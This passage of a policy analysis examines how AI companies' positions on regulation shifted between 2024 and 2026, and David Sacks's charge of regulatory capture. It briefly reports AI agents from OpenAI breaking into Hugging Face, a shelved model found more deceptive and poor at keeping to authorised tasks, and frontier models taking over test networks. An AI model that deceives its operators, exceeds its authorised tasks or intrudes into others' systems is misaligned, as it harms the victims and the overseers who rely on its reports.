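It is also unclear how much influence donors have over the candidates who won. Leading the Future spent $200,000 on Nathaniel Moran, who co-sponsored the AI Kill Switch Act. It spent more than $2 million supporting Byron Donalds for governor of Florida, and Donalds then came out in favour of state AI regulation. But a lobby needs fewer supportive legislators to block a law than to pass one. Jesse Hunt, a spokesman for Leading the Future, said after the election that regulation "cannot pass without 60 votes in the Senate". The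 network still has more than $20 million, and its effect on the next Congress may be easier to see in amendments to bills than in the election results.

### How the companies changed their positions

In 2023, AI companies described themselves as firmly "pro-regulation". The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, calls that promise fickle. The table covers four of these companies from 2023 onward.

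| Company | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Opposed SB 1047, preferring federal rules | Offered Washington cooperation in return for regulatory relief; lobbied against SB 53; supported the weakened RAISE Act | Asked California to strengthen SB 53; called in September for mandatory national rules |
| Anthropic | Asked for large cuts to SB 1047, then cautiously favoured it | Endorsed SB 53; supported the weakened RAISE Act | Called for a government power to block releases; later drafted a bill with a narrower one |
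| Google | Opposed SB 1047 | Signed the EU's code with reservations | Demis Hassabis, head of its AI laboratory for most of the year, supported a slowdown |
| Meta | Opposed SB 1047 | Refused to sign the EU's code; set up two super PACs | Signed the voluntary White House accord |

OpenAI changed its position the most. In March 2025 it wanted relief from regulation, and 18 months later it was asking for compulsory rules, though it still preferred federal rules to state ones. The change came after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 and fifteen state attorneys general warned the company that it might have broken the law. OpenAI may have learned something about the danger from the break-in, but it also had good legal and political reasons to look cooperative, and the timing fits both explanations.

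Anthropic's main change in position on regulation came on 10 June, when Amodei wrote that it was "time to go beyond transparency to more serious and binding regulation", as Turan (2026) reports. He wanted the government to test models as it tests aircraft, and cited the hacking abilities that frontier models had shown. The suspension of Fable 5 cannot have caused this change, because the Commerce Department forced the company to withdraw the model on 12 June.

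The suspension probably made a law more attractive to everyone else. Before June, a developer that opposed regulation could hope to be left alone. Afterwards it faced unpublished standards and a private letter with criminal penalties. A statute with deadlines and a right of appeal would be an improvement. Public opinion also made a law more attractive, because by Election Day two-thirds of voters thought AI would do society more harm than good. Hashim expects companies to soften their opposition further as they prepare for a possible Democratic president.

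### "Go ahead": the September calls and Sacks's reply

On 12 September 2026 Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, urging the industry to develop new capabilities more slowly. OpenAI's Sam Altman, Hassabis and Elon Musk of xAI agreed with him, according to WLRN. Trump dismissed the idea two days later, asking when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that could "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy".

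Sacks answered on 13 September in a post reprinted by Townhall (2026), a conservative opinion site. He wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI had a "duopoly" at the frontier and, by their own account, a growing lead. He said they could slow down immediately if their unreleased models frightened them, and he would support them. But demanding a particular set of regulations first, he wrote, would look like "blackmail of the public and the political system".

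Trump expected strict regulation to ruin the leading companies, which contradicts Sacks's view that those companies wanted it because they would gain from it.

### How rules could protect the leaders

Sacks's post is short, but it draws on an argument with several parts, each of which works differently.

The simplest part of the regulatory capture charge is that fixed costs burden small companies more than large ones. Suppose an annual audit, including the staff to prepare for it, costs $5 million. That is 0.05% of revenue for a company with $10 billion in revenue, but 10% for a company with $50 million, which may decide not to train a frontier model.

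Licensing adds delay. If approval takes three months and a new model stays competitive for six, a challenger loses half of its model's useful life while the market leader keeps selling one that is already licensed. An approval queue also favours companies that know the officials. OpenAI kept technical staff in Washington while the government tested GPT-5.6, an expense that a laboratory with fifty employees could hardly afford.

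Evaluators can favour a company without being dishonest. They may have formed their idea of good practice by working with one developer, and then mark down a rival that does things differently. Sacks told the two companies to stop pretending that METR was independent when it was "intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff", and objected to the same evaluators policing weaker competitors.

He also suspected the companies of wanting protection from the courts. A developer whose model had passed an official review could tell a jury that it had done everything the government asked. Finally, he saw the potential for a cartel. If two leading companies agree to train new models less often, both save money and neither loses customers to the other. OpenAI lobbied for antitrust protection for sharing information, but did not say in its filing what it wanted to share. Safety researchers at rival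 companies have good reason to warn each other about a jailbreak, but not to discuss launch dates or prices.

### How well the argument survives

Exempting smaller companies removes most of the disadvantage that fixed compliance costs would give them. The FRONTIER Act, for instance, would require audits only from companies that have spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years. For a company at that minimum, a $5 million audit would add about 1.5% to its annual AI spending. A rich challenger such as xAI would not be exempt, but it could afford an auditor. Anthropic says that transparency rules should apply only to developers of the most powerful models.

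Thresholds would not prevent a queue for government testing. The state laws and the FRONTIER Act would not create such a queue, but the aircraft-style system that Amodei wants might, if the government had too few testers. The review that the federal government calls voluntary might also create one. Sacks's warning therefore applies much more strongly to licensing than to disclosure or audits, and the fixed maximum review period that De Mooy proposed would remove most of the danger.

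The companies' behaviour is hard to reconcile with his theory. Leading developers should have welcomed strict rules if those rules reliably protected them, but OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, and OpenAI's president paid for a campaign against the legislator who wrote the RAISE Act. Andreessen Horowitz's opposition fits the theory better, because the firm invests in many smaller developers that such rules might exclude.

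Regulatory capture can also mean getting weaker rules. Industry lobbying helped remove the audits from SB 53, weaken the RAISE Act and cut the maximum federal review by two-thirds. Most of the successful lobbying between 2024 and 2026 similarly reduced the industry's own obligations. The camp favoring stricter rules may prove to have written them for its own benefit, but it has had fewer opportunities to do so.

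The argument against "go ahead" is that a company that slows down alone loses customers, staff and investors to its competitors, while someone else creates the danger almost as soon. Sacks thinks the two leaders are too far ahead for this to matter. But they compete with each other, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 roughly matched Claude Mythos Preview on British hacking tests within weeks. A pact could solve that problem, and Sacks wrote that the easiest solution was "for you to agree not to build it". Yet he also told them to stop asking for changes to antitrust law, which makes agreements between competitors risky. He is right that neither company needs permission to slow down by itself, but his post does not explain how they could safely do it together.

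### Two delays and what they cost

A company's statements and its donations to a campaign for regulation are weak evidence that it sincerely fears the technology. Statements are easy to make, and a company this rich can easily afford a donation, which it would also make if it wanted to shut out competitors. Delaying a product is better evidence, because a company that wanted only to appear cautious would try to avoid the loss.

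OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model did not meet the company's standards in alignment tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had more trouble keeping to authorised tasks. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so it probably lost only weeks of sales, not a whole generation of models.

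Sacks had already offered an explanation for behaviour like this. After Hugging Face, he wrote that it was "simply good business" to give up some power for reliability, since customers dislike unpredictable models and a damaging cyberattack could lead to enormous lawsuits. That is plausible for GPT-6.1 Astra, because few companies want an agent that deceives them. It weakens the case for altruism as the motive, but a safety test that also protects sales is more likely to survive commercial pressure.

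Anthropic's delay is harder to explain in this way. On 30 November, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, until January. It wanted the time to improve security and alignment, and he said no incident had prompted the decision. Smaller research projects would continue. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improved, and said it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research.

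The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026) that Anthropic's six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days, or about 5 to 7% of the delay. Much of the difference arises because Anthropic's other research continues and its competitors have not stopped.

The forecast can support either side. Sacks could say that Anthropic chose a gesture that required little sacrifice and changed almost nothing, while Amodei could say that the forecast shows why one company's restraint is not enough. Both are partly right. Six weeks is too short to fairly test what one company could achieve alone, and outsiders would learn far more about how frightened Anthropic is from a year's delay. But even then, OpenAI, Google and the Chinese developers would be free to continue.

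In September, Sacks promised that slowing down would "buy goodwill for the next conversation". In December, Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026) reported that he had called Amodei's November proposals "regulatory capture".

### Truth, motive and benefit

Much of this dispute confuses three questions: whether a company's claim is true, why the company makes it, and who gains from the rule it proposes. Answering one does not settle the others. The table covers three claims that companies or their donors have made.

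| Claim | Is it true? | Why make it? | Who gains from the proposed rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier models can carry out serious cyberattacks | Yes, on test networks without active defenders | To warn people, and to advertise a powerful model | Pre-release review helps defenders, but also companies with staff in Washington |
| State laws will hold back American AI | There is little sign of it so far, since the main state laws are similar | To save developers and investors trouble and money | Overriding the states without an equal federal law helps developers of every size |
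| A company that slows down alone achieves little | Largely, on the forecast for Anthropic's delay | To explain a real dilemma, or to excuse carrying on | A compulsory wait before using much stronger models helps rivals close behind the leader |

A developer's motive matters most when outsiders cannot check its claim. Anthropic's claims about hacking no longer had to be taken on trust once a British government body had watched its model take over a network. But outsiders still have to rely on Anthropic's word about the evidence it removed from METR's report, and its commercial interests are a good reason to doubt that word.

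The compulsory wait is hard to reconcile with Sacks's charge of regulatory capture. It would fall first on whichever company had the strongest model, and give the others time to catch up. Amodei's proposal would therefore hold back Anthropic more than most of its rivals if it is in front, but would help Anthropic if it expects to fall behind. Legislators cannot tell which he expects, but they can write the rule to treat every leader alike and let someone other than the companies decide when a model is strong enough to trigger the wait.
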